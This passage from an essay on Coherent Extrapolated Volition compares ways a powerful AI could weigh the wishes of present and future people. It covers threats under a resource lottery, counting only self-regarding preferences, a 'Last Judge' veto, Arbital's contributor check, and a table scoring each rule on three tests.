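This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the majority should let the 1 per cent use all the resources if the 1 per cent agree to do no harm. If hell is 1,000 times as bad, the lottery is worth −9.01. The majority should then accept a guaranteed punishment worth −9, and the minority will offer it if they prefer it to a 1 per cent chance of inflicting the full punishment. Cederborg points out that the only limit on the lesser punishment is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. One person in a million could take everything if the threat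 were about a million times as bad as heaven is good.

Future people make the problem worse even if they all turn out to be kind. If the designer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that later people will want to torture heretics, and allocates future people's seats by probability, torturers will get about 1 per cent of those seats. Present people would then have to make concessions to fanatics who may never exist.

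Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from this lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Thomas Cederborg says on a forum profile that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade. Removing the lottery wouldn't easily fix the problem, because any majority, however narrow, could then do what it liked to everyone else.

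Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over preferences that are about them. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approved of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone. The AI would also ignore the aliens' wish that humans not exist. The unborn can't approve of anything yet, but the AI could still count our concern for their well-being and ignore any wish we had to hurt them.

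In the two-group model, this would raise the overlap from −0.5 to 0 if each group's opposition were about the other group's people, but not if it were about land. A wish to keep a mountain wild is not obviously a wish about the shepherds, although the shepherds might see it that way. A defender of CEV has suggested a looser version of this, in which each person or small group has more influence within its own boundaries, as people now do in their homes or countries. This would help two groups that can live apart, but earlier and later people have to use the same mountain.

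### A check by a smaller group

Another safeguard lets a large group propose an outcome and a smaller group accept or reject it. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the future the AI intended to create and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests that the judge could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, as one way to keep any other information from reaching the programmers.

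Arbital also describes a longer procedure, in which the AI first works out what everyone alive would want on reflection. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them vote only for or against the first result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject the new result too, the AI shuts down and the designers think again.

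Suppose the first stage counts everyone equally, including future people, and present people check the result. They approve it if it leaves them no worse off than if the resources went unused. When the overlap is 0, full inclusion gives present people 0, so they approve it and each future person gets 1 unit. When the overlap is −0.5, present people would get −0.5, so they reject it. If both groups would ignore each other given unchecked power, the second attempt has nobody left to count, so the AI shuts down and everyone gets 0.

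Both groups would have done better under a compromise that gave present people's aims slightly more than a third of the resources. Present people would have ended up just above 0 and future people just below 0.5. But the procedure removes people's thoughts about the coming vote before it works out what they want, so that the vote cannot influence the proposal. This stops the contributors from steering the result by threatening to reject it, but it also prevents a bargain that would have satisfied them.

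The obvious objection to a check by present people is that it lets earlier generations veto the future. Arbital notes that if the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at its plans, the lack of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them. Yudkowsky expected even good futures to contain things that horrify us. If he was right, a judge who rejects whatever is horrifying may reject every good future.

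The longer procedure reduces this risk because it relies on what the contributors would think on reflection, rather than their first reactions, and blocks a result only if they would find it too horrible to allow, not merely because they would prefer something else. A Greek who came to see the appeal of a long life would allow our world, but if he still despised it after full reflection, he would reject our world and his judgment would prevail. The designers could try again after a shutdown, but the same people would judge the next attempt.

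Arbital defends the contributors' veto on the ground that "our own power may not be used against us". This is a reasonable reply to a living person who demands that the contributors run an AI they would regret having built. It is less convincing when the contributors are deciding the conditions of life in 2300, because building the AI doesn't obviously give them a right to everything it can control.

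### Three tests

The table compares how well each rule protects present people from being outnumbered, how well it resists attempts to change the result by creating people, and whether it prevents one generation from ruling permanently.

| Rule | Being outnumbered | Manufactured people | Permanent rule by one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the resources for the future | Present people keep their half | Copies can take over the future half | One generation controls half |
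| Warnings without commands | Numbers can block but not command | Copies can block too | Later people can stop projects but not start them |
| Joining on arrival | Delays it | Weak unless someone limits who arrives | Prevents it |
| Bargaining | Present people keep nearly everything | Strong unless the new people are useful | Allows it |
| Parliament, one delegate each | Present people keep 1 per cent | Weak | Prevents it if the unborn have delegates |
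| Check by present people | Blocks the worst results | Can reject a replaced population | Present people can block change but not direct it |

Bargaining limits the influence of manufactured people only while they have nothing to offer. It would give no weight to people who want only a warm room, but a great deal of weight to a trillion copies of Dr Evil that could run factories or design weapons. A check by present people is only as good as their reflective judgement, but it is the only rule here that lets anyone reject a world full of easily pleased people.

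No rule in the table does well on all three tests. Protecting present people from being outnumbered conflicts with preventing one generation from ruling permanently. A rule that guarantees present people's aims a fifth of the resources forever gives one generation permanent control of that fifth. A larger guarantee protects present people better but leaves later people less to decide for themselves.

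A designer could reduce the conflict by letting the guarantee expire when the people it protects have died. Suppose resources arrive evenly over a hundred generations and each generation controls only what arrives in its own time. Present people would then control 1 per cent of the total, which would be enough for someone who mainly wants good health, friends and interesting work. But someone who wants the forests to stand for ever could protect them for only one generation.
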